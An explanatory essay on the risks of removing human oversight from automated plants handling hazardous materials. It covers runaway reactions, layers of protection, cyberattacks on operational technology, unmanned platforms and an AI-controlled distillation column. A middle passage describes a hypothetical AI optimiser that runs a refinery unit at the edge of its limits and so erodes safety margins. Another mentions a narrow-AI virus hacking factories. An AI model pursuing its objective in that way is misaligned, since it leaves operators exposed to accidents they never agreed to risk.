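# Fully automated plants handling hazardous materials: the risk of removing human oversight, and the safeguards proposed

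## How a hazardous plant is kept safe, and what people do in it

Chemical works, refineries, fuel depots, nuclear sites and some laboratories handle hazardous materials, which are toxic, flammable, explosive, radioactive or infectious substances that can cause serious harm if they escape. A loss of containment is an escape of such material from the vessel, pipe or room meant to hold it. Plants today are partly automated, and AI has begun to control some units, including at ENEOS in Japan and Borouge in the United Arab Emirates. In a fully automated plant, no person would watch, decide or intervene, on site or remotely, during normal operation or an emergency.

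Critics of that step argue that it removes the checks that catch faults, so a software failure or a hack could cause a catastrophe. Others hold that automation prevents more accidents than it causes. Still others argue that safety depends mainly on protection that is independent of whatever runs the plant, or that designers should remove the hazard itself. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the safeguards are and which of them need a person.

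### A reactor that must be cooled

In an imagined reactor, a steel vessel of several thousand litres, two liquids react and give off heat. A stirrer mixes them while cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel. The reaction is steady at 60 °C. If the contents get much hotter, they start to decompose, the pressure rises, and a toxic gas forms.

An overheating reaction can keep getting hotter because its heat output rises faster than the cooling. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a rule of thumb that the rate of heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel's contents and the water in its cooling jacket. Suppose the water is at 20 °C and the two rates balance at 60 °C. At 90 °C the reaction gives off eight times as much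 heat, while the jacket carries away only 1.75 times as much. The temperature then climbs rapidly until the ingredients run out or the vessel fails. Chemists call this thermal runaway. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 accidents, identifies cooling system failure as the most frequent cause. A stopped stirrer or a wrong mixture can also cause it.

Something very like this happened in Dalton, Georgia, on 12 April 2004, when MFG Chemical tried to make its first production batch of a compound used in rubber. The reactor overheated and released a cloud of toxic vapour into the neighbourhood. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reconstructed the night in *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006).

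### The safeguards, from the inside out

Designers surround a hazardous process with layers of protection. A diagram in *Functional safety* (2016), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, shows control and monitoring as the innermost layer, followed by prevention, mitigation, the plant's emergency response and then the community's. Operators appear beside the devices in the innermost layer and again further out.

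The innermost layer is the control system, which consists of the instruments, computers and valves that keep the process at its intended conditions. In the example, it measures the temperature, opens the cooling-water valve when the temperature rises, and slows the feed. An operator picks the recipe, starts the batch, and can switch a valve to manual control. *Control systems*, HSE's guidance for assessing major-hazard sites, notes that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. HSE wants assessors to treat a control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count the system as protection. It also prefers measuring the stirrer's torque to measuring its shaft speed, because a shaft still turns after its blades have broken off. Similarly, it prefers measuring the flow of cooling water to relying on a signal that the pump is running.

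If the temperature still reaches 70 °C, an alarm sounds automatically, but the operator has to notice it, work out the cause, and stop the feed or find more cooling. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* contrasts this manual step, which is open to human error, with a relief valve, which works by itself. When safety depends on an operator acting, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits the basic form of alarm and response with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most.

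Operators also need the means to respond. The Dalton operators watched the reactor go from 0 °C to about 22 °C, then to 39 °C ten minutes later, and then to 48 °C, about ten degrees above the peak they expected. By then the whole charge was in the vessel and they had no way to increase the cooling. Their console displayed temperature and weight, but to read the pressure they would have had to walk up to a gauge on the reactor. When a gasket blew out, they could only leave.

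When the temperature in the imagined plant reaches 80 °C, the safety interlock shuts the feed and turns the cooling full on, without anyone having to notice a problem. A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that forces the plant into a safe state when a limit is passed, whatever the control system commands. The sensors, logic and valves that carry out such interlocks are separate from the control system and make up the safety instrumented system. People choose the limit beforehand, test the system and authorise any overrides. Some interlocks act earlier and block a dangerous command, such as an order to add feed while the stirrer is stopped.

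This reactor is harder to bring to a safe state than a machine that can be switched off. The European Commission explains that if cooling fails, the temperature rise depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel. Shutting the feed therefore works well only if the recipe adds one ingredient slowly. If everything is already loaded, as at Dalton, an interlock would have to keep the cooling going or inject a chemical that stops the reaction. Either action needs power, water or pressurised gas, which may already have failed. Slow addition is a modest example of inherently safer design, which removes or reduces the hazard itself instead of adding devices to control it.

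The relief valve comes next. A spring holds it shut until the pressure inside lifts it. Many reactors instead have a bursting disc, a thin plate that tears at a set pressure. Neither needs electricity, software or an operator, but an engineer has to choose the size and the pressure correctly. In 1976, at Seveso, near Milan, the reaction in a vessel left without stirring or cooling went out of control, and the vessel released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Its disc was set at 3.5 bar to guard against excess pressure in the compressed air used to move materials into the vessel. A lower setting would have vented the reactor at a lower, less dangerous temperature, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*.

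Pressure relief protects the vessel by letting gas out, so something else has to catch the gas. This can be a second tank, an enclosed building, or a scrubber, which washes the gas with a liquid that neutralises it. The tank and the building work passively, while a scrubber runs automatically but needs someone to keep its pumps working and its liquid fresh. The Seveso plant had no device to collect or destroy what came out, and Dalton's vent pipe discharged at the ground beneath the reactor.

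Emergency response is the outermost layer of protection, and people do most of it. Gas detectors can trigger a siren, but people evacuate nearby residents, close roads and treat the injured. Dalton had no community siren, so police officers without breathing equipment went into the cloud to warn residents from their cars and door to door. The reactor vented for nearly eight hours. More than 200 families left home, and 154 people, including police and ambulance crews, needed decontamination and treatment. Removing a plant's staff would leave emergency response just as dependent on people, but without those who know what is in the vessel.

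Six layers give a great deal of protection if each works regardless of the initial fault and of whether any other safeguard has failed. A safeguard that meets this condition is called an independent protection layer. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each step up meaning a tenfold lower probability of failure. If the reactor's control system, alarm and interlock all share one thermometer, and it sticks at 60 °C, none of them responds as the vessel heats up. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables several safeguards at once. Another example is a power cut that stops the stirrer, the cooling pump and the scrubber together.

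People can produce the same result by hand. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an explosion that injured 29 people. The pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked.

### What people check

Responding to alarms is only part of the work people do. A plant undergoes five checks over its life, and they fail in different ways.

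Monitoring the process from the control room is the most visible job people do in a plant. A good operator compares readings, notices a trend before any limit is reached, and recognises a combination that no alarm covers. The work needs enough people. HSE commissioned a study after it saw chemical sites shrinking their operating teams, because it was concerned that smaller crews would lose control of abnormal and emergency conditions. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed a method for identifying when a crew is too small to control a process.

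Workers who walk the plant can see, hear or smell problems where there may be no instrument. In 2012 an employee at a chemical works in Himeji, Japan, saw white smoke coming from a tank of acrylic acid and raised the alarm. The tank had too few thermometers for the control room to detect the reaction inside. At Seveso, maintenance staff heard a whistling sound as the disc burst. In both cases, gas was already escaping when workers noticed the problem. The Himeji tank later exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people. A thermometer in the right place would have given an earlier warning.

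Maintenance and proof testing deal with faults that don't show in normal running. For example, a shut-off valve that has stood open for two years may have seized, and this won't be apparent until the interlock has to close it. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such failures. For interlocks that seldom have to act, HSE's rule of thumb is that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the average time between failures, and of the average time between demands. Testing can also introduce a fault. The European Commission describes an explosion at a new computer-controlled pesticide reactor. Staff blocked the temperature controller while they tested the microprocessor, then began production with it still blocked. The operators paid no attention to the recorded temperature, which rose from an intended 30 °C to more than 120 °C, and the explosion injured six of them.

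In change approval, a competent person assesses how a new recipe, part or setting would affect the hazard before anyone uses it. HSE says the purpose is to prevent unauthorised modifications and also authorised ones that are "ill conceived". At least seven of the accidents the European Commission studied happened where there was no such procedure. At a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, the company began adding a reactant all at once instead of in four portions, and later enlarged the batch, without putting either change through its approval procedure. Nobody analysed the temperature-control problems that occurred in eight of 32 earlier batches, and in 1998 a runaway reaction injured nine employees.

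A dangerous change can look harmless, as it did at Dalton. MFG had tested its recipe in a 30-gallon vessel and then moved to a 4,000-gallon one. Volume grows with the cube of a vessel's width and wall area with the square, so a vessel of the same shape at that size has only about a fifth as much cooling surface per litre of contents.

The last check is refusing a bad instruction. An operator told to restart a reactor with a failed cooling pump, or given a recipe that makes no sense, can say no and ask why. Software can block only the commands that somebody foresaw and wrote into an interlock. Operators can also refuse commands nobody foresaw, but less dependably, since they need to know the chemistry and have the standing to stop production. The Dalton procedure set no limit on how fast to add the main ingredient. When the transfer looked likely to take many hours, the operators, whose training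 had given them no reason to object, raised the pressure and finished in under an hour.

### Degrees of automation

"Automated" covers several arrangements, and they remove different checks.

| Arrangement | Who or what adjusts the reactor | Who can intervene if it overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | Control system, supervised by operators | Operators on site |
| Remote operation | Control system, supervised from elsewhere | Operators at a distance, through the network |
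| AI that advises | Operators or control system, after a recommendation | Operators |
| AI that controls, with supervision | AI, within limits that people set | Operators, who can take over |
| Full automation | Software, with or without AI | No person |

Interlocks and relief valves can protect a plant however it is operated. Remote operation keeps human judgement, but operators no longer walk around the plant, and they depend on a network link that can fail or let an intruder in. If AI only advises, a person still makes the decision. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies urge more caution about AI that controls the plant directly, because trouble can escalate before operators are aware of it. They recommend limiting such control where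 there is no human in the loop. A plant run by a simple program with nobody watching would also be fully automated, even without AI.

Full automation ends three of the five checks during operation: the watching, the walking and the refusing. Technicians could still visit a stopped plant to test its valves, and engineers could still approve changes from an office. This leaves open whether they would do so as well without operators to report what seems odd.

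### Three ways for the reactor to go wrong

Pumps seize, sensors drift and valves stick more or less at random. Spare equipment is a good defence against such faults. For example, with three thermometers and a rule that two must agree, one broken thermometer does no harm.

Spare copies don't protect against software and specification errors, because each copy contains the same mistake. If an engineer types 180 °C instead of 80 °C as the interlock's limit, none of three identical computers will act until the temperature reaches 180 °C. A specification can also be wrong when every device works as specified. The Dalton chiller was working properly that night, but MFG's engineer had sized the cooling system for a later step, in which acid is neutralised, and had never analysed the heat of the main reaction. HSE asks for careful design and review to guard against such errors, and for safeguards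 that use different technology.

Past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack because an attacker, unlike an accident, can choose which faults occur together and when. The target is operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. An intruder could try to disable the interlock, then raise the reactor's temperature setting while showing the operator a steady 60 °C. AI gives attackers further openings, and CISA warns that they can manipulate its data, models or software to bypass safety measures.

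## The case that removing people removes the last check

Critics of full automation argue that people protect a hazardous plant against faults that its interlocks were not designed to handle. The argument below combines points from several authors.

1. Designers cannot foresee every fault that a plant will develop.
2. People at the plant catch some of the faults that the designers did not foresee.
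3. Full automation removes those people and, in time, the skills they had.
4. A software fault or a hack can act on every automatic layer at once.
5. Some plants hold enough hazardous material to cause a catastrophe if it escapes.
6. So in a fully automated plant of that kind, one unforeseen fault or one successful attack can cause a catastrophe that people would have had a chance to prevent.

Nearly all the claims in this argument are empirical. Accident and near-miss records could show how often people catch what devices miss, and psychologists can test whether unused skills fade. Whether one fault or intruder can reach every automatic layer depends on how a given plant is built. A spring-loaded relief valve has no software to corrupt, so the claim that every layer can be reached is fully true only where the valve is missing or is too small for the pressure that a hacked control system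 can produce. The site's inventory records the quantity of material, but the harm it could do varies with the wind and with who lives nearby. Full automation removes the operators by definition, and designers cannot list faults they have failed to imagine, but how many such faults remain in a mature plant, and how serious they are, are empirical questions.

People also cause accidents, so every premise of this argument could be true and a plant could still be safer without them. Suppose that in a thousand years of operation the automatic safeguards would let through *a* serious accidents, that people would catch a fraction *c* of those, and that people's own mistakes would cause another *b*. A staffed plant then has *a*(1 − *c*) + *b* accidents and an unstaffed one has *a*, so removing the staff makes matters worse only if *ac* is greater than *b*. If ten accidents would get past the safeguards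 and people would catch three, the plant is safer with its staff as long as they cause fewer than three. This is a simplification, since new software may raise *a* just as the staff leave. Supporters of automation think *b* is large, while critics think *c* is large or that the accidents people catch are the worst ones.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants. Four years earlier, operator errors had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In response, managers, designers and regulators called for operators to be taken out of such systems altogether (Strauch, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, 2017). Bainbridge's paper helped to explain why removing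 operators could make things worse.

Bainbridge pointed out that designers who regard the operator as unreliable make mistakes too, and that those mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody may have planned any support. The plants she had in mind still had operators to take on those tasks. A fully automated plant has nobody to deal with situations that the designer could not work out how to handle.

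Automation also weakens the skills that those leftover tasks require. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who spends years watching a screen can become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has been controlling a process also has a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that, to build this picture, operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over. Operators may not have that long during a runaway reaction like Dalton's.

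Someone who takes over from a failed automatic system is out of practice and has little information, when the process may need unusual handling. Practice on a simulator helps, but instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge also recorded a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

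CISA and its partner agencies recently raised the same concern about AI. They warn that staff who rely on it may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. They advise companies to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors and their own senses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It cites studies that link sustained AI use to lost skills and poorer recognition of abnormalities, and adds that newcomers may never learn the job. Its example of an expert relying too much on AI is a software developer working in an unfamiliar programming language, not an operator in a control room.

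Bainbridge's work gives little support, however, to simply keeping a person watching the screens. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and must be done by automatic alarms. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

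She also wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. Where none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the process. She favoured automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She defended keeping operators in practice, by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. The share of faults that people catch, *c*, therefore depends on practice and falls as automation takes over the ordinary work. By the time a plant is down to one bored supervisor, dismissing that person may reduce safety only a little, because most of the loss has already happened.

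### Westin's forecast and what happened

By 2015, concern had shifted from operators losing their skills to companies dismissing their engineers. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that August, Ken Westin, a senior analyst at the security company Tripwire, warned that manufacturers were automating their plants and letting the engineers go. Defense One's *The Robots Taking Your Job Could Get You Killed* reported his reasoning. Engineers had designed the control equipment decades earlier for reliability and efficiency, and had relied on physical access controls for security. Companies then connected that equipment to their office networks without assessing the added risk. If an intruder began to open and close valves, a company would need engineers to find and fix the problem, but it would already have dismissed them. Jason Larsen, of the security firm IOActive, spoke at a demonstration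 of how valve movements alone can build up enough heat and pressure to destroy a container.

Westin predicted that within two years attackers would compromise a major manufacturing plant and people would die. No such attack became public in that time. The closest case was in the summer of 2017, when malware called Triton was found in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which shut down without injuring anyone. Defense One said that such fears had increased security spending, which benefited people like Westin.

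Attacks with physical effects have since become common, but they mostly stop work. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 publicly recorded attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences in industry, transport or infrastructure, down from 76 in 2024. Criminals demanding ransoms carried out most of them. The cases it highlights include halted car production, cancelled flights and a grounded container ship. Attacks by states and political activists, who do set out to cause physical effects, doubled to 14. Waterfall, the company behind the report, sells protective equipment, though it expects its count to be too low because many victims do not disclose attacks.

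This record counts heavily against Westin's timetable. It is weaker evidence about unstaffed plants, because in several of the attacks people were there to limit the damage. In late July 2026, attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people with a two-person public works department, an operator found on Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Residents drew on stored water while crews looked for the cause, and workers then restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S.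 water systems* reports that the town disconnected the plant from the internet and staff kept running it by hand. The City of Maple Plain (2026) lost some automated control functions on the same day and announced that its staff had kept the water running.

An attack on a heat and power plant in Poland shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The *Energy Sector Incident Follow up Report 2025* from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, credits the operators' prompt response with keeping the outage short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The operators did not know they were responding to an attack, and the company at first blamed the interruption on a mistake by a contractor's engineers.

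In 2025 attackers twice crippled the Russian government systems that track animal products. Some meat plants switched to printed certificates and kept receiving meat. Ginter and colleagues report that others had automated so much that they had no manual method to fall back on, and processing stopped at many plants for days.

None of these attacks released a hazardous material. In Minnesota and Poland, people restored a service that had already failed, and Braham meanwhile had a tank of water in reserve. Stopping a runaway reaction within minutes is much harder.

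### Hacked factories and neglected ones

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger catalogue many ways AI might end civilisation, including some that involve industrial plants. They imagine a computer virus with narrow AI, meaning AI that is very good at a limited task such as finding security holes or writing deceptive emails. The virus might adapt itself to many types of equipment and, among other things, hack factories to produce toxic chemicals.

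They mention that possibility in half a sentence and don't explain how it could happen. Ordinary chemistry could cause it, since a loss of cooling alone makes the reactor in the earlier example form a toxic gas. The virus matters mainly because it could spread through a common make of controller and cause emergencies at many plants on the same night. Fire crews from a whole region can converge on one burning plant, but with many plants in trouble, the operators at each site might be the only people available to respond.

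Turchin and Denkenberger's other scenario is neglect, which needs no attacker. They write that many facilities, including nuclear plants, stores of spent nuclear fuel and dams, become dangerous without intensive maintenance, and that industries which could once run without computers are coming to depend on them completely. Full automation would add another way for neglect to begin, because if a war, an epidemic or a bankruptcy kept technicians away, an unstaffed plant might run for months while its shut-off valves seized and the liquid in its scrubber went stale. Staff on site would see the maintenance work piling up and could stop production.

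Designers could handle part of this by programming a plant to shut down whenever a proof test is overdue. That works if the plant has a safe state that needs no power or upkeep. Spent fuel in a cooling pool has no such state, because it keeps giving off heat long after the reactor has stopped.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe scenarios and leave estimating their probabilities to future work. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they judge that a virus confined to a single domain, such as infrastructure, would not cause extinction. A toxic release that killed several thousand people would fall far below their threshold, though it would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. Their paper therefore supports the claim that hacked or neglected plants could do serious harm, but it does not help readers judge how likely that is.

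### An optimiser that breaks no limit

Designers can also miss a fault that arises without a hacker or a broken part, when the software does exactly what they asked. Ian Sutton's *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* describes a hypothetical AI that controls a crude unit, the part of a refinery that heats crude oil in a furnace and separates it in a tall column. The AI's goal is to process as much oil as possible within sensible limits set by its designers: the furnace must not overheat, and the column must not flood, which happens when vapour rises so fast that the liquid cannot drain down.

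The AI finds that operating very close to those limits raises production by 1–2%. It never crosses a limit, but the unit no longer has room for the small upsets that happen in any plant, such as a drifting instrument, a sticky valve, or a sudden drop in reflux, the condensed liquid that flows back into the column to cool it. Sutton adds that many existing optimisers already tend to operate close to limits, though without full autonomy.

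Suppose, for illustration, that an upset heats the furnace by 2 °C a minute. If the furnace normally runs 30 °C below its limit, there are fifteen minutes to correct the problem. If it runs 4 °C below, there are two. The smaller margin also means that more upsets reach the interlock. Suppose the number rises from one every ten years to one a year. If the interlock fails once in every hundred demands, an accident will happen about every hundred years instead of every thousand, even though the interlock is as reliable as before.

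An alarm sounds only when a reading crosses a preset limit. Every reading in Sutton's crude unit is within its limit, so no alarm sounds. A person can also consider things that nobody wrote into the software, such as how the unit ran last winter, why an older colleague always kept the furnace cooler, and how often the night shift has had to step in lately. Operators who know what the margin was for can object to losing it even though no rule forbids the loss. Bainbridge thought that a person could not check each of a computer's decisions in real time, and could only judge more generally whether they were acceptable. A person might judge in this way that running permanently at the edge of the limits is unacceptable.

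Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, which Bainbridge called camouflage. Suppose scale slowly builds up inside the cooling jacket of the reactor that runs at 60 °C. The control system compensates by opening the water valve a little further each week, from 40% to 60% and eventually to 95%, and the temperature stays at 60 °C. The temperature alarm sounds only after the valve is fully open and the reactor starts to heat up, when no extra cooling is available. Someone who looked at the valve could have asked weeks earlier why it was so far open.

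Engineers can address both examples with better software. They can put an alarm on the valve's position, and Bainbridge herself recommended that automatic systems check for unusual movements in the process. They can program Sutton's optimiser to stay 20 °C below the furnace limit. But they can only do this for problems they have thought of, and the argument for keeping people rests on the problems they have not. People may miss those too. An operator who sees the furnace temperature creep up over two years may come to regard the higher figure as normal, and managers are unlikely to complain about an extra 1–2% of output. A crew that joined after the optimiser took over would have no memory of the wider margin.

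## The case that automation makes plants safer

Supporters of automation think that *b*, the number of accidents caused by human error, is larger than critics allow. Operators tire, misread instruments and switch off safeguards that get in their way. Examples include the disabled relief valves in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin and the hurried transfer at Dalton. A control system works the same way at any hour and can check hundreds of readings every second for as long as it runs, while a person watching a display that rarely changes soon loses attention, as Bainbridge noted.

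The second part of the argument is that an explosion in a plant with nobody on site destroys equipment and stops production but kills no operators. This would hold even if automation prevented no accidents.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, reports the view of Vimal Kapur, the company's chief executive, that people in refineries, hospitals and data centres can no longer keep up with the situations that existing automation does not handle. Bainbridge saw much the same problem in 1983, but Kapur's remedy is more automation, in the form of AI that runs physical equipment, which his company sells.

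### Leaks that begin with people at work

In Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, leaks often begin while someone is working on the equipment. Vinnem and Røed (2015), in *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations*, examined all 78 leaks reported from process equipment between 2008 and 2014 with an initial rate above 0.1 kg of oil or gas a second. About 60% happened during manual work on systems that are normally under pressure. The most common activity was preventive maintenance.

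*On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry* (Vinnem, 2012) found that failures were more frequent during preparation for maintenance than during the maintenance itself. Crews had often done this preparation on the night shift, a practice Vinnem saw strong reason to change.

In *A Study of Maintenance as a Cause to Incidents*, Metcalfe, Røed and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 leaks from 2018 to 2021 and judged that maintenance had contributed to 18 of them. In 13 of those 18, something went wrong while the work was being done. They also cite research by Okoh and Haugen that linked maintenance to 44% of 183 major accidents in the United States and Europe.

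Metcalfe and colleagues define maintenance broadly, including planning, setting requirements and learning from faults. Their figures therefore cover neglected maintenance as well as botched maintenance, and don't mean that plants would be safer with less of it. They also reviewed 17 investigations of serious incidents and judged that maintenance had contributed to every incident, although only ten of the original reports had reached that conclusion. Problems with the goals and requirements for maintenance contributed to 16 of the incidents, and poor execution to two.

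Most of the errors in the leak records also occurred outside the control room. If six leaks in ten begin while a technician is working on the equipment, replacing the control-room operator with software leaves those leaks just as likely, because somebody still has to change the valve. A company can reduce them by using fewer valves, or valves that need less maintenance. The Norwegian record therefore supports simple, reliable equipment more directly than it supports full automation.

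### Platforms with nobody on board

Offshore companies have built such equipment for decades. A normally unattended wellhead platform brings up oil or gas from a few wells and pipes it to a larger platform or to shore. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), which the engineering consultancy Ramboll wrote for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, lists 148 of these platforms in British waters (a quarter of all platforms there), 47 in Dutch waters, and more than a thousand in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico, but only five in Norwegian waters.

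Staff elsewhere can monitor these platforms and shut them down remotely, so they are not fully automated. *HSE Engineering of Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Pat-El, Mol and Drenth, 2016) explains that companies' main motive for building them in the Dutch and British sectors was to develop fields too small to pay for a permanently staffed platform, not to improve safety.

"Unmanned" covers very different amounts of human work, as Ramboll's figures show:

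| Kind of platform | Typical interval between visits | Maintenance hours on board per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with helideck, fire water and processing | A day to a week | Not given |
| Simple, with helideck | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 |
| Simple, reached by boat | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 |
| Minimal, with no crane or processing | 6–24 months, in theory | Under 500 |
| One or two wells on a small deck | Half a week to two weeks | Not given |

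The smallest platforms get frequent visits because they usually stand in shallow water near the coast, where boats can easily reach them, and designers have had less reason to cut the number of trips.

Automation can greatly reduce the time people spend exposed to hazards. Suppose a staffed platform has 20 people on board day and night, or about 175,000 person-hours a year. A simple unstaffed platform that crews visit by boat for 2,000 person-hours of maintenance a year has about 1% of that exposure. If accidents were equally frequent on both platforms and happened at random times, deaths on board would fall by about 99%.

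Most of the Norwegian leaks, however, began during manual work, when at least one person was beside the equipment. Removing a permanent crew protects the people who would have been asleep, eating or working elsewhere on the platform, but not the technician who opens the wrong flange. That technician becomes safer only if the platform needs less manual work. Ramboll therefore recommends corrosion-resistant materials and as little equipment as possible, all of it proven. For rarely visited platforms, it recommends that crews replace a whole module instead of repairing it on the spot.

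Ramboll describes unmanned platforms as very safe and reports that the Danish sector had no lost-time injuries (those serious enough to keep someone off work) on them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Denmark had only 14 such platforms, two of them complex and frequently visited. At the rates in the table, the other 12 would account for 32,000 to 48,000 maintenance hours a year, roughly the working time of 16 to 24 full-time employees. If offshore work caused one lost-time injury per million hours, an illustrative rate, those 12 platforms would average one every 20 to 30 years. A few decades without one would then be unsurprising even if time on board were no safer, hour for hour, than on a staffed platform.

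### The risk of a visit

Visits also bring dangers that a resident crew faces less often. A technician boarding from a small boat has to reach a ladder in a moving sea. Many companies now use a motion-compensated gangway from a larger vessel, which is easier, but Pat-El and colleagues warn that people can fall from it or get caught between it and the platform. They add that the risk is hard to calculate because data on gangway failures are scarce.

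HSE's *Risk of collision with offshore installations from attendant vessels* (2025) warns that more ships are striking the oil, gas and renewable energy structures they serve, partly because other tasks distracted the people responsible for keeping watch. Supporters of automation can cite those collisions as human error, though critics can also count them among the risks of visits.

If a fire breaks out during a visit, the crew has to get off a small structure quickly. A vessel waiting at a distance must first come alongside, and preparing the gangway then takes another one to two minutes. A manufacturer that Pat-El and colleagues consulted said a vessel that stays close can have its gangway ready in 20 to 30 seconds. However, a vessel that stays close is more likely to hit the platform and is more exposed to the fire.

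Safety equipment can add visits, because technicians have to inspect it. Ramboll wants designers to leave out safety features that add little protection but require regular checks. But a single failed gas detector can leave part of the platform unmonitored and force an unplanned visit. Pat-El and colleagues suggest overlapping detectors, so that if one fails, another covers its area. The extra detectors also need maintenance, which limits the benefit.

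Visitors may also know the installation less well than a resident crew would. Ramboll found that operational faults "count very high" and stressed that visitors should be familiar with the platform. It suggested having a dedicated team look after all of a company's similar platforms, so that technicians could gain experience even though they seldom see any one of them.

Postponing a visit is not always safer. Salus Technical's *Case Study* (2023) describes a company whose backlog of safety-critical maintenance on several unattended installations had grown during the pandemic. The company had booked a barge with a gangway to clear the backlog, but some equipment needed attention sooner, which meant frequent helicopter flights. The company asked Salus to weigh the danger of flying people out against the danger of leaving the equipment as it was.

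Even newer designs need a good deal of human work. Aker Solutions and Aker BP have developed a concept for an oil or gas processing platform that people would enter only for maintenance. The NTNU thesis *Evaluation of Safety Systems at an Unmanned Production Platform* puts its planned staffing at 56 days a year.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest-running example of AI in direct control of a chemical process is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level or the quality of the product suffers. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible, to save steam.

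Conventional control could not meet both goals at once. An ordinary control loop adjusts a valve according to the gap between a reading and its target, and it works poorly when rain or a change in the raw material disturbs several conditions at once. More advanced software, which uses a mathematical model to set the targets for such loops, had also failed on this column. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). They could make a mistake in any of these roughly 35,000 rounds of adjustments a year.

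Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually comes to favour actions that score well. On a real column, the program would have had to make its early mistakes with real butadiene, so the engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the program there. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says in Yokogawa (2023) that the design of the score is the key to the method. The designers built knowledge of process control into the score.

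Before the AI moved any valve, the engineers tested it against past operating data, including periods when the plant had problems, and then against live data. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the settings they accepted into the control system by hand. If engineers could not explain what the AI was doing, they went back to training it.

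The AI then took direct control of the two valves, within limits set by fixed rules. It had no control over the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which stayed active, and the emergency shutdown equipment remained separate from the control system. Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional operation, and the companies had a plan for a malfunction. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

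From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) under human monitoring, without anyone taking manual control and without producing anything that failed its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned him several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it.

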